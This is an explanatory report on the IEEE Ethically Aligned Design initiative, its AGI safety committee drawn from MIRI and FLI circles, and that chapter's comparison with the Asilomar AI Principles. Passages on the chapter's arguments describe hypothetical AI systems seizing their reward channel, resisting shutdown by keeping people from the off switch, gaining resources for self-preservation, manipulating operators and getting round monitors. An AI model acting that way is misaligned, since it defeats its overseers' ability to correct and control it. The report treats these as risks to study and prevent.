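# The IEEE Global Initiative and the AI safety community

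## How AI safety organizations took part in the Initiative

The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems ("the Initiative") is a programme of the standards arm of IEEE, the engineering body. It began in April 2016. Its main product is *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD), a long report on how engineers should take ethics into account when they build AI. EAD came out in two drafts (December 2016 and December 2017) and a First Edition (2019). Most of it deals with systems already in use or close to it, and with their effects on privacy, jobs, legal responsibility and war. One chapter of the first draft looked much further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs about as well as people across intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. The two chairs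 of the committee responsible for that chapter worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), nonprofits that worked on the dangers of such systems.

### The Initiative and its drafts

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the world's largest technical professional organization, with over 400,000 members in 2016. Its Standards Association writes specifications, such as Wi-Fi, that let equipment from different makers work together. When it launched the Initiative, IEEE had more than 1,100 active standards and another 500 in development. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol who co-chaired one of the Initiative's committees, cited this record as a reason for joining. He wrote in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) that most earlier efforts on robot ethics had been national, while IEEE had worldwide reach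 and influence.

Konstantinos Karachalios, the Standards Association's managing director, justified the launch by pointing out that machines were taking on increasingly critical and sensitive tasks, so their designers should put ethics first. Around the release of the second draft, IEEE added that it wanted to get past both "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" surrounding these technologies, and that it expected ethical design to reduce fear. That aim made MIRI a slightly odd participant, since its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for years that a badly designed superintelligence could kill everyone. But IEEE opened participation to any individual, or representative of any organization, committed to the ethics of autonomous systems.

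The Initiative ran under a Standards Association scheme called Industry Connections, in which people work out their ideas about a new technology before anyone proposes a standard for it. Members planned to meet in person for the first time in August 2016, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in The Hague. Each committee wrote one chapter of the Initiative's document, naming "issues" and proposing "candidate recommendations" for them, so called because they were not yet settled. A separate Drafting Committee of seven was responsible for reworking the texts with the committee chairs, and IEEE's general counsel, Eileen Lach, reviewed the whole document.

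IEEE published version 1 on 13 December 2016, eight months after the launch, and asked for public comments by 6 March 2017. It received more than 200 pages. Version 2 followed in December 2017 and drew more than 300 pages, which IEEE posted in *EADv2 Feedback*, changing only the font and spacing. Between the two drafts, the Initiative grew from about 100 experts to more than 250, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. EAD grew from over 80 issues and candidate recommendations to over 120.

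*Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD) has a weaker status than the IEEE name might suggest. The first draft (2016) states in capitals that it is not an IEEE standard. IEEE also denied that it was a position, a policy statement or a formal report, and called it a "working reference tool". The views in each chapter were those of the individuals who wrote it and did not commit IEEE or the universities, companies or nonprofits where those individuals worked.

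### MIRI and FLI

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. In October 2016, two months before version 1 appeared, MIRI (2016) described its work as basic research on technical questions about smarter-than-human AI. It aimed to understand such systems more deeply and formally, so that researchers would be better able to design them in line with human interests. Much of this work was mathematics. MIRI depended on donors and was in the middle of its most ambitious fundraiser to date. It mentioned neither policy nor technical standards when it introduced itself, so it was not an obvious participant in a standards programme.

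FLI fits more easily. It started in 2014 and works on large-scale risks from technology, including nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. It made research grants, organized conferences and campaigned. Its AI work always covered near-term problems as well as distant ones. According to Mallah's biography in the first draft, his topics at FLI ranged from unemployment and the legal problems of autonomy to "deep value alignment", the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people actually want. In January 2017, a few weeks after version 1, FLI held the conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles.

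### The roster of December 2016

IEEE printed the full membership of every committee, with affiliations, at the back of the first draft. The AGI committee had six members.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, and Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, co-chaired the committee. Mallah was also director of advanced analytics at the software firm Cambridge Semantics and had more than fifteen years' experience of developing AI algorithms and managing teams that did so. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student in the theory of computing group at the University of California, Berkeley, and was already publishing essays on how people could keep control of AI systems as these became more capable. Bart Selman was a professor of computer science at Cornell. Carrick Flynn was a research assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom,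 whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought the subject to a wide audience. Roman Yampolskiy directed the cyber security laboratory at the University of Louisville and had co-written a paper on safety engineering for AGI. Going by these affiliations, nobody on the committee worked at a company trying to build AGI, though such companies were the main audience for its advice.

People from the same circles sat on other committees too. Mallah chaired the committee on autonomous weapons and sat on the Executive Committee, a group of fifteen that gave strategic guidance to the whole Initiative. Bourgon was a member of Embedding Values, the committee on how to build a community's norms into a machine. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of FLI, was also a member. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist from the University of Padova then on leave at IBM, co-chaired Embedding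 Values and belonged to the Executive and Drafting Committees. She was also on FLI's scientific advisory board.

Three University of Cambridge researchers from AI safety circles sat on the General Principles committee, which was responsible for the chapter meant to underpin the rest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. The philosopher Huw Price had co-founded that centre, but IEEE listed his affiliation as the university's newer Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher at Oxford's Strategic AI Research Center who was finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University, sat on the Law committee.

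The table sets these twelve people against the size of each of the eight committees that wrote a chapter.

| Committee | Members | Of whom from AI safety circles |
|---|---|---|
| General Principles | 16 | Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin |
| Embedding Values | 25 | Rossi (co-chair), Bourgon, Tallinn |
| Methodologies for Ethical Design | 14 | none |
| Safety and Beneficence of AGI and ASI | 6 | Bourgon and Mallah (co-chairs), Christiano, Selman, Flynn, Yampolskiy |
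| Personal Data | 21 | none |
| Autonomous Weapons | 9 | Mallah (chair) |
| Economics and Humanitarian Issues | 9 | none |
| Law | 17 | Brundage |

That comes to fourteen seats out of 117, or about one in eight. Some people held several seats, so the fourteen seats represent twelve people, while IEEE put the total number of contributors at "over one hundred". Whom to include is a matter of judgement. The count would rise to fourteen people with Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had warned publicly about the loss of control over advanced AI and was on the weapons committee, and Stephen Cave, who ran the Centre for the Future of Intelligence and was on the Embedding Values committee. Counting only people from MIRI and FLI would leave four. Bourgon and Mallah held staff posts, Tallinn was a founder and Rossi was an adviser.

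The safety community was a small minority in the Initiative, and MIRI was formally represented by one person, who held two seats. But the community was concentrated in the AGI committee, the smallest of the eight. Everyone on that committee either worked for an organization concerned with advanced AI or had taken up the subject in their own research. Nobody from the larger group of lawyers, privacy officers and roboticists sat on it to argue the other side.

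### What a seat on a committee shows

The roster is good evidence of who held which post on one date, but much weaker evidence of authorship. IEEE cautioned that a listing indicated only membership of that committee, and that members "may not have achieved final consensus" on the content. It is quite possible that one of the six disagreed with part of the AGI chapter or hardly worked on it.

Other people also contributed to the text. The Drafting Committee went over the chapters, and IEEE separately thanked several dozen people who had contributed to the document at a European meeting of the Initiative. They included Anders Sandberg and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute, who are not listed on any of the committees. Still, the chapter's endnotes give some indirect support to the natural guess that the committee wrote its own chapter. They cite an essay by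 Christiano, Yampolskiy's paper on safety engineering, several works by Bostrom and one by Yudkowsky. A committee with different members would probably have cited different works. But this is an inference about the chapter as a whole, and is not evidence that Bourgon or Mallah wrote any particular sentence.

MIRI and FLI had staff on the committee, but IEEE stated explicitly that a member's contribution was not an endorsement, "implied or otherwise", by the member's institution. The chapter was the AGI committee's text, so it would be wrong to call it "MIRI's recommendations to IEEE", even though MIRI's chief operating officer co-chaired the committee.

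Even this much surprised some onlookers. Many readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009, followed MIRI closely and were used to thinking of its concerns as a fringe interest among engineers. One reader wrote "Whoa" in *IEEE released the first draft of their AI ethics guide* after finding that the draft had a section on superintelligence that quoted Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, another early writer on the risks of advanced AI. The reader also noticed that IEEE thanked MIRI by name for "seminal efforts" in AI ethics.

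The thanks were less of a distinction than they seemed on LessWrong. MIRI was one of twelve organizations in that list, along with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (the field's main scientific society), OpenAI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and AI Austin, whose executive director was the Initiative's own vice-chair. FLI was in a second list, of eleven recent reports and policy documents, for its *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. That list also included reports from the White House and the British House of Commons. Still, MIRI's supporters would have expected IEEE to ignore it, so it is understandable that a regular reader of LessWrong would be surprised to see it listed with such respectable organizations.

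### Who stayed, and what the two organizations did next

A little over two years later, the First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) still listed Bourgon and Mallah as chairs of the AGI committee, although IEEE left their chapter out of that edition "for timing reasons". Mallah and Rossi also remained on the Executive Committee, which five of its fifteen members from 2016 had left. Rossi still co-chaired Embedding Values, now with the Brown University psychologist Bertram Malle.

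By 2019, Mallah had given up one post. Peter Asaro of the New School, an ordinary member of the weapons committee in 2016, had become its chair. The General Principles committee also had new chairs. The 2019 acknowledgements list only committee chairs, so they do not show whether Christiano, Selman, Flynn and Yampolskiy were still involved.

By then the Initiative had grown much larger, and the Standards Association's Board of Governors credited the First Edition to more than a thousand experts. The board also endorsed the edition and offered it to governments and businesses for guidance, which went further than IEEE had in 2016. Even so, IEEE kept the disclaimer that the views in it were the authors' own. The edition did not include the AGI chapter, so the board's endorsement did not extend to the committee's work.

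MIRI and FLI have since moved much further into policy, mostly independently of the Initiative. In December 2023 Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, gave a written statement to the AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings that US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened with outside experts. Bourgon's session covered risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". MIRI went on to prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, its main work in 2016, and it now works for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. FLI called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in February 2025 it published a proposal for AI safety standards. The Initiative has also continued, but neither organization has a visible role in its new plans. Its Executive Committee agreed on a renewed version in 2023, and IEEE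 announced that the renewed Initiative would produce a report titled "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance".

The Initiative's published records contain no evidence that Mallah's years in a standards body led to FLI's later interest in writing standards, or that Bourgon's committee work led to his appearance before senators. The rosters and acknowledgements stop in 2019, before any of these proposals, and do not describe what MIRI or FLI learned from the work. Both organizations also had stronger reasons to turn to policy in 2023, after ChatGPT had made advanced AI a subject for legislatures. The experience at IEEE may have helped too, though this is only a guess.

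## What the chapter on general and superhuman AI recommended

The AGI chapter takes up seven pages of IEEE's first draft. The committee addressed it to AI developers and the institutions that employ them, and made no requests of governments. It began by claiming that very capable AI could change the world as much as farming or industry did, and could bring great prosperity, but only if researchers made a concerted effort to steer it that way. Most of the chapter describes what that effort should involve.

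### Why mistakes become more dangerous

Engineers often give an AI system an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes, and the system looks for actions with high scores. If the formula leaves out something people value, nothing in the system protects it. This may not matter much in a weak system, which finds few ways to raise its score. The committee argued that the same faulty formula becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable, by which it meant able to optimize more complex objectives, more autonomously and in more domains.

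The committee took its examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Christiano and colleagues. A system might try to take control of its reward channel instead of doing the task the reward was for. It might go wrong in situations unlike those in its training, or try a harmful action just to learn what happens.

The committee also used a more contentious argument, from Bostrom and Omohundro. Some intermediate steps, called "convergent instrumental subgoals", help with almost any final goal. A system for proving theorems and a system for running a factory would both do better with more computers, and neither could do its job if someone switched it off. So a sufficiently capable system would probably try to gain resources and preserve itself, unless its objective explicitly discouraged this. The argument assumes a system that plans ahead in pursuit of a stable objective,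 and is weaker for other systems. In 2016 it rested on theory, and the committee said only that such behaviour was "likely".

The committee advised teams to prepare early. It said they should expect to put much more effort into safety as their systems improve, and should cultivate a "safety mindset". The phrase adapts the "security mindset" of Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert. Someone with Schneier's mindset asks how a product could be made to fail, whereas engineers normally ask whether it works when people use it as intended. An AI system that searches for high scores may fail even without an attacker, by finding a gap in its instructions. The committee suggested that teams study adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a system go wrong.

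### Five research goals

The committee set five goals for all AI research teams, including those with no plans to build AGI:

1. Contribute to research on concrete safety problems, such as those in the Amodei paper and in a research agenda from MIRI.
2. Make systems transparent, so that their operators can understand how they reason.
3. Build secure environments in which to develop and test potentially unsafe systems.
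4. Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile inputs, unfamiliar situations or a sudden jump in their own abilities.
5. Make systems corrigible, so that their operators can shut them down and modify them.

For transparency, the committee wanted debugging tools and enough theory to explain how and why a system works. The explanation had to be good enough to ensure that the system would still avoid the failures above after a rapid gain in ability or a move from a small test environment to the wider world. Testing alone cannot ensure this, because it covers only the conditions of the test.

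Developers are still far from this goal in 2026. Leading models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language, but this gives operators only a partial view, because the written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.

The committee took its definition of corrigibility from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, most of them at MIRI. Operators can shut down and modify a corrigible system, which helps them do so or at least does not resist. The hard part is the system's incentives. Suppose a delivery robot expects 10 points for finishing its round and 0 if someone switches it off. It scores better by keeping people away from the switch. If its designers offer it 12 points for being switched off, it scores better by provoking people into doing so. Both incentives disappear only if the points for shutdown exactly match what the robot would otherwise have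 expected, and that expectation changes from minute to minute. Even then, the robot has no reason to keep the switch working.

Soares and colleagues left the problem of corrigibility open. The committee also cited work by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau on learning systems that people can safely interrupt, but this didn't solve it either. The committee was asking developers for a property that nobody yet knew how to guarantee, which is perhaps why it listed corrigibility as a research goal.

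### Building safety in from the start

The committee expected safety to be hard to add late. It argued that the way people develop a system affects how hard the system is to align with its operators' interests. One extreme was the human brain, which natural selection produced by hill climbing, or keeping whatever small changes happened to work. Brains are very hard to understand as a result, and reworking one so that it could be trusted with vast resources and unchecked power would be, in the committee's words, "quite an engineering feat". The other extreme was a perfectly rational and understandable machine. The committee thought real systems would fall in between, as products of both human design and hill climbing. It therefore recommended that teams choose a method that leads to an easily aligned system, because they might be unable to change methods later.

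The chapter's main illustration comes from the programming language C. A computer needs a way to determine where a piece of text ends. C stores "HELLO" as five letters followed by a zero byte, which marks the end. The alternative is to store the length first, as a 5 followed by the letters. According to the committee, the developers of C chose the zero because it saved memory and allowed elegant code.

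A C program usually copies text until it reaches the zero. If the program has set aside eight bytes and an attacker sends twenty letters, it fills the eight bytes and then writes the remaining letters over whatever is next in memory. This is called a buffer overflow, and an attacker who picks those letters well can sometimes use it to take over the machine. In 2016 the committee counted buffer overflows among the most common and damaging kinds of software vulnerability. If the length came first, the program could compare twenty with eight before copying anything. A careless programmer could still leave out the comparison, so the other format would not have prevented every overflow. The committee claimed only that C's developers could "perhaps" have avoided the problem by thinking about security too.

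It is a good example of a reasonable early choice that became very hard to reverse because so much software now depends on it. It is a weaker guide to how bad the consequences might be, since programmers have been repairing overflows one at a time for decades, whereas the committee feared that even a small defect in a sufficiently capable AI system could have a very large impact. Developers have since moved a long way towards the hill-climbing end of the range. They train today's leading models with gradient descent, an automatic form of hill climbing, which they adopted because it produces capable systems, not because those systems are easy to align.

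The committee proposed a rule of thumb that potentially dangerous systems should be "safe by design", meaning that they should not need outside precautions if everything goes to plan. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators would not qualify if it failed to do so only because its developers had limited its actions, however well those limits worked. The committee still wanted teams to use monitors, tripwires and limits on action, but as fail-safes rather than as the first line of defence. The committee did not explain why in the chapter, but the reason is probably that restrictions cover only what their designers thought of, and a more capable system can find more ways around them.

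### Review boards and trustworthy operators

The committee also considered the researchers, who would have to judge whether a system might harm them, its users or the public. They might even have to ask whether some AI systems, or the simulations these systems produce, matter morally in their own right. In making these judgments, they would be biased toward optimism about their own work.

The committee recommended review boards like those that already oversee research in medicine and social science. Any organization trying to create very capable and autonomous AI should set up a board of impartial experts from different fields to follow each project from its start. The board and the researchers should also agree in advance which events will trigger a special review. The committee suggested triggering one when a system greatly outperforms expectations, rapidly improves itself, or fails to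 be corrigible. Agreeing on these triggers beforehand makes sense given what the committee believed about bias, since a team with a surprisingly good result has a strong incentive to continue.

The committee named Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Lucid AI, as already having boards, citing a magazine article by John Havens, the Initiative's own executive director. The committee did not say in the chapter who should appoint a board or whether a board could stop a project. In the same draft, the committee on methodologies for ethical design went further and asked for an independent, internationally coordinated body to oversee whether AI products meet ethical criteria. It started from a proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", named after the American drug regulator.

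Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators test their models, including METR, a nonprofit, and the British government's AI Security Institute. These evaluators have a narrower job than the boards the committee wanted, which would follow a whole project from its start.

A board is of limited use if the people running the system cannot be trusted. The committee therefore asked for designs that would lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". This is in some tension with corrigibility. A corrigible system lets its operators modify it, so dishonest operators can modify it for dishonest ends. A system that resists bad operators is to that extent not corrigible, and it might also resist good operators whom it has misjudged. The committee recommended both properties and did not explain how to combine them. The tension remains even if corrigibility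 covers only shutdown and modification, not obedience in general, because operators who can modify a system can redirect it.

### What to share and what to keep back

The last of the four issues was that very capable AI could transform the economy and the global political landscape, which made it important who had information about it. The committee praised the academic tradition of openness and worried that commercial incentives would erode it. It wanted researchers to discuss safety problems and share good practice freely across companies and countries. It also wanted any researcher who thought a lab was falling behind the best safety practice to be able to tell the wider research community "without fear of retribution".

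For everything else, the committee thought the case for openness was "not quite so clear-cut". Publishing a result helps anyone who wants to build a powerful system, whatever their intentions, and a lab should weigh that risk against the benefits. This is sensible, but the line between safety research and other research is hard to draw. For example, the committee recommended sharing tools that make advanced systems easier to understand and work with, but such tools would also help a team make its systems more capable. The committee ended the chapter by encouraging developers to adopt Bostrom's common good principle, that superintelligence should serve all humanity and widely shared ideals.

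### Whose work the committee cited

The chapter has 30 endnotes citing 23 different works. Three of the works come from MIRI, five come from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and another six have a committee member as an author. The other nine include those by Omohundro and Schneier, the article by Havens, and three Wikipedia pages about programming. Seven of the 30 notes cite Bostrom.

In 2016 few people published on the safety of AGI, so any list of sources would have been fairly narrow. But the committee cited nobody who argued that the problem was remote or misconceived, a common view among AI researchers at the time. Engineers who learned about the subject through IEEE would have found out what the safety community thought but very little about why others disagreed.

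### What changed in the second draft

In Version 2, released in December 2017, the chapter ran to ten pages. The committee kept its main concerns and explained them more fully to newcomers. It added definitions of intelligence, AGI and ASI. The first version of the chapter had mostly used the phrase "highly capable" systems, and IEEE had explained the term AGI in a description of the committee at the back of the document. The committee also warned readers against anthropomorphism, the habit of imagining that machines have human motives. The warning fits the argument about objective functions, which requires only a faulty formula and a powerful search and doesn't assume that the machine has malice or ambition.

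Two other additions made the subject less remote. The committee cited a survey of experts on when AGI might arrive, and it used everyday robot accidents as a starting point for thinking about larger ones. Forecasts of AGI have varied widely, so the survey could show that many experts took the prospect seriously, but not that they were right. The robot accidents were probably the better introduction for IEEE's readers, since engineers already know how to investigate an accident.

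The biggest substantive change was to the warning about retrofitting. In 2016 the committee had warned that some systems might be "quite difficult" to align. Now it added that some architectures might not be alignable at all. If so, a team that starts with the wrong design cannot fix it later with extra effort and may have to abandon it, so the early choice of method matters much more. The committee also changed the wording of the common good principle.

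### Left out of the First Edition

IEEE left three chapters out of the First Edition: the AGI chapter, one on autonomous weapons, and one on extended reality, which covers technologies such as virtual reality. The page headed "How the Document Was Prepared" gives timing as the only reason. All three chapters were still under review, and once IEEE had accepted them, they could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or in another IEEE publication.

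According to IEEE, reviewers considered how mature each chapter was, whether it was consistent with the others and with IEEE's policy statements, and IEEE's need to stay neutral in areas where it might become active later. A chapter on superintelligence could have raised problems on any of these points. The First Edition includes chapters on well-being and affective computing that were new in version 2, so a late start by the committee cannot be the whole explanation. Extended reality is not a very controversial subject, which counts against the suspicion that IEEE held back only controversial material. The committee may just have missed a deadline. The December 2017 draft appears to be the last version of the chapter that IEEE published.

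### Fail-safe design and later IEEE work

Even without a final chapter, the committee's ideas could have reached engineers through a standard. IEEE encouraged members of the Initiative to propose standards projects based on their work, and one of the resulting projects, P7009, is close to the chapter's subject. IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the request that launched the project, proposed procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. The standard would also give developers and operators clear technical criteria for stopping a failed operation safely. Danit Gal, a scholar at Peking University according to IP-Watch (2017), chaired the working group.

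The P7009 project overlaps with the AGI committee's five goals, which included graceful failure, but there is little sign that it came from the committee. The project request does not mention AGI, and it lists Havens's contact address. In the First Edition, IEEE named the committee behind eight of its fourteen ethics standards projects, but for P7009 it named only the IEEE Reliability Society, which supported the work.

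P7009's stated purpose was to limit the harm from systems that keep running after a malfunction. The committee was more worried about systems that work exactly as built and competently pursue the wrong objective. A fail-safe might still help in that case. Fail-safes are the part of the committee's advice that most resembles an IEEE standard, but the committee regarded them as the last line of defence.

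The working group planned to finish by October 2019. IEEE did not approve the standard until May 2024 and published it that July (IEEE, 2024). Wallace, in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, placed it among the Initiative's standards and explained that its developers had drawn partly on published evidence. In November 2024 IEEE approved a follow-on project about how to intervene when autonomous systems behave anomalously. That project may be a little closer to the committee's concerns, since a system can behave anomalously even when no part of it is broken.

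The renewed Initiative's plans also include language similar to the chapter's. IEEE wants its planned report on AI governance to promote a "Safety First Principle" and "Safety by Design", including in the development of generative AI. The committee used nearly the same words as "Safety by Design", but the phrase is common in many fields of engineering, so the similarity is weak evidence that anyone went back to the 2016 text.

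## How the chapter compares with the Asilomar AI Principles

The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of FLI's January 2017 conference, are 23 short statements about how people should develop AI. They address many of the same topics as the AGI chapter in far fewer words. Some of the same people supported both efforts, and the AGI committee later took one of its sentences from the Asilomar list.

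### How FLI made the principles

The conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian site where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. More than 100 people took part, including economists, lawyers and philosophers, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. The Future of Life Institute admits only invited guests to its conferences, according to its *Asilomar AI Principles*, whereas anyone could send IEEE comments on its draft.

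The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision for the technology. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes its method. FLI staff read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage it, and condensed the list by looking for overlaps. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added several new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. Finally, FLI surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

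FLI sorted the Asilomar principles into three groups. The first five concern research, including its goals, funding and culture. The next thirteen come under "ethics and values" and range from privacy to autonomous weapons. The last five, on "longer-term issues", are the closest to the AGI chapter.

FLI published the principles as an open letter, which 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed. The signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

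At least seven people on IEEE's 2016 roster also attended the conference or signed the principles. Kay Firth-Butterfield, the Initiative's vice-chair, signed the principles, as did Rossi and Yampolskiy. Price and Tallinn, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre CSER, gave talks or appeared on panels (CSER, 2017). Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist on the Embedding Values committee, and Ryan Calo, a law professor on the Law committee, both attended. Of these seven, only Yampolskiy belonged to the AGI committee. Its co-chair Mallah worked for FLI, but FLI credited its account of the drafting only to "The FLI Team", so his part in it is unclear.

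In *Patrick Lin Interview*, Conn (2017) asked Lin, an attendee and a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, why he had signed FLI's list. Lin answered that Stanford, IEEE and the White House had each put out their own principles, and that somebody now needed to consolidate them. He called FLI's work "something like a meta-analysis".

### One sentence in three documents

In his 2014 book, Bostrom proposed a common good principle that sets two conditions for building superintelligence. It must benefit everyone, and it must serve "widely shared ethical ideals". The AGI committee quoted the principle at the start and end of its December 2016 chapter. A month later, Asilomar Principle 23 listed the same two conditions in reverse order and added that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". In version 2 of EAD, in December 2017, the committee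 replaced Bostrom's wording with Asilomar's and cited FLI.

The new words in the Asilomar principle make it harder to evade, although they are strictly redundant, because something done for everyone's benefit is not done for one country's. Without them, a government could more easily argue that its own lead in superintelligence would be good for the world, and a company could argue the same about its profits. The Asilomar wording explicitly rules out this argument for states and organizations, the two kinds of body most likely to build such a system. But it doesn't restrict who may build superintelligence, so one company could develop it alone and still comply, as long as everybody benefited.

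Lin thought Principle 23 might be the most ambitious of all, because people would first have to agree on a common set of values, and everyone would propose their own. This objection applies equally to Bostrom's version and to both drafts of the chapter, since they all depend on widely shared ideals.

The change of wording is the strongest evidence that either document directly influenced the other, because the committee adopted a distinctive phrase and named its source. It is much harder to show that EAD influenced the Asilomar list. FLI read earlier reports, but it could have found Bostrom's sentence directly in his book.

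One other resemblance is in Principle 12, which says people should have the right to "access, manage and control" the data they generate. Three weeks earlier, IEEE had published a recommendation from its personal data committee that people should be able to "access, manage, and control" how others share their data. These verbs are common in writing about privacy, and FLI cited nobody, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

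### The longer-term principles

Principles 19 to 23 each have a counterpart in the chapter.

| Subject | Asilomar AI Principles | AGI chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and timing | 19: avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI | No upper limit and no dates in version 1; a survey of expert forecasts in version 2 |
| Scale | 20: possibly a profound change in the history of life on Earth | Possibly a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution |
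| Planning for risk | 21: effort in proportion to the expected impact, especially for catastrophic or existential risks | Much more effort on safety as capabilities grow |
| Self-improvement | 22: strict safety and control measures | A special review if a system rapidly improves itself; designs that stay safe through a sudden gain in ability |
| Common good | 23: for all humanity, not one state or organization | Bostrom's wording in version 1; Asilomar's in version 2 |

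The Asilomar list is blunter about the risks. In the text of its 2016 chapter, the AGI committee used "dangerous" and "a very large impact" but not "existential" or "catastrophic". An engineer could have read the whole chapter without learning that some of the writers cited in the endnotes feared human extinction. The committee did not explain its choice of words, but it may have been trying not to put off IEEE's readers.

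A principle with 90% support can still hide a lot of disagreement, as Principle 19 shows. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list and agreed that researchers should not make unjustified assumptions. But he told the Future of Life Institute that the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was much more worried about job loss and about terrorists using AI to kill people. Yampolskiy defended the principle by comparing AI safety to cryptography, where researchers assume the worst case. He argued that nothing would be lost if AI turned out to be less capable than they had assumed. This doesn't fully answer Weld's complaint that worrying about the worst case distracts people from more likely harms.

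The word "commensurate" in Principle 21 raises a problem. Lin asked Conn to imagine a disaster that would affect everyone in the world but had a one in 100 million (0.000001%) chance of happening. If it would kill 7.5 billion people, roughly the world's population in 2017, the expected toll is 75 deaths, which would justify only modest precautions. But if planners also count the future generations who would never be born, the expected loss can exceed that of almost any ordinary danger, however small the probability. Lin therefore doubted that expected impact was always a good guide. The committee's advice avoids this calculation by tying effort to how capable a system is, which a team can partly measure, but the committee did not tell teams how much effort would be enough.

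Principle 22 covers only systems that people have designed to improve or copy themselves. The committee's special review would also cover systems that improve unexpectedly.

### Openness and races

Under Principle 4, AI researchers and developers should have a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency. Under Principle 5, their teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. These aims can conflict, because a leading lab that publishes everything helps its rivals catch up, and a closer race gives all of them more reason to hurry. The Asilomar list does not address this conflict. The committee's advice deals with it better, because it recommended full openness only for safety research. But the committee, unlike the Asilomar participants, did not discuss races between labs as a problem in their own right.

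Lin saw a practical obstacle to both principles because there was no single AI community to have a culture. Doctors, lawyers and architects need training and a licence, so their professions can hold them to a code of ethics, but anyone who can write code can work on AI, with or without a degree. The AGI chapter has the same problem. As a professional organization, IEEE was a natural place to try to set such norms, but nobody has to join it to build an AI system.

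### Alignment, control and corrigibility

Under Principle 10, on value alignment, designers of highly autonomous systems should be able to assure that the systems' goals and behaviour match human values for as long as they operate. Under Principle 16, people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. Neither principle requires corrigibility, which concerns what happens after a mistake.

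Suppose a hospital chooses to let an AI system schedule its operations. That choice follows Principle 16, and if the system's goals match what patients and staff want, the system also satisfies Principle 10. But if the goals are slightly wrong and the system keeps postponing difficult cases, the hospital needs the system to be corrigible, meaning that the hospital can stop it and change it without the system working around the change. None of the 23 principles mentions shutting a system down. The "control measures" in Principle 22 could include shutdown, but only for systems that improve or copy themselves.

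The chapter and the principles differ in a similar way on transparency. Principle 7 requires that people be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. The AGI committee set a more demanding standard, wanting developers to understand a system well enough to prevent the harm. An explanation afterwards would be of little use for a system that could do irreversible damage.

The two texts also differ on whose values count. Principle 10 refers to "human values" in general. The AGI committee usually wrote about aligning systems with the interests of their operators, a smaller group whose interests might harm everyone else. Rossi's committee, Embedding Values, said in the same IEEE document that the values to build into a system are mostly specific to a community and a task. Rossi nevertheless described Principle 10 as the one closest to her heart. She wanted to extend it to systems that work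 closely with people and let those people make the final decision.

Lin worried that because some people have bad values, a system that perfectly matches its owner's values could still be dangerous. The AGI committee had tried to address this by asking for designs that lead to good outcomes even with untrustworthy operators. The nearest Asilomar equivalent is Principle 17, under which those who control highly advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes that a healthy society needs, not subvert them. That principle applies to the people in control, whereas the committee wanted the system's design to provide some of the protection.

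### What each leaves out

The AGI chapter is far more specific about methods than the Asilomar list. It gives advice on secure test environments, on choosing an approach that makes alignment easier, and on treating monitors and tripwires as a last line of defence. The Asilomar list has no equivalent advice, and it does not include review boards.

Both the chapter and the Asilomar principles address the moral standing of AI systems. The committee told researchers to expect the question and cited Sandberg's work on the ethics of brain emulation. The full text of Principle 2, in the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles*, lists questions that deserve research funding, including what "legal and ethical status" AI should have. The committee went further only by asking developers to consider the question during their own projects.

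The Asilomar list covers many subjects that the chapter does not, including privacy, the use of AI by judges, shared prosperity, links between researchers and policymakers, and an arms race in autonomous weapons. Most of these gaps exist because other IEEE committees wrote about personal data, law, economics and weapons. The Asilomar list is therefore closer in scope to EAD as a whole than to the AGI chapter.

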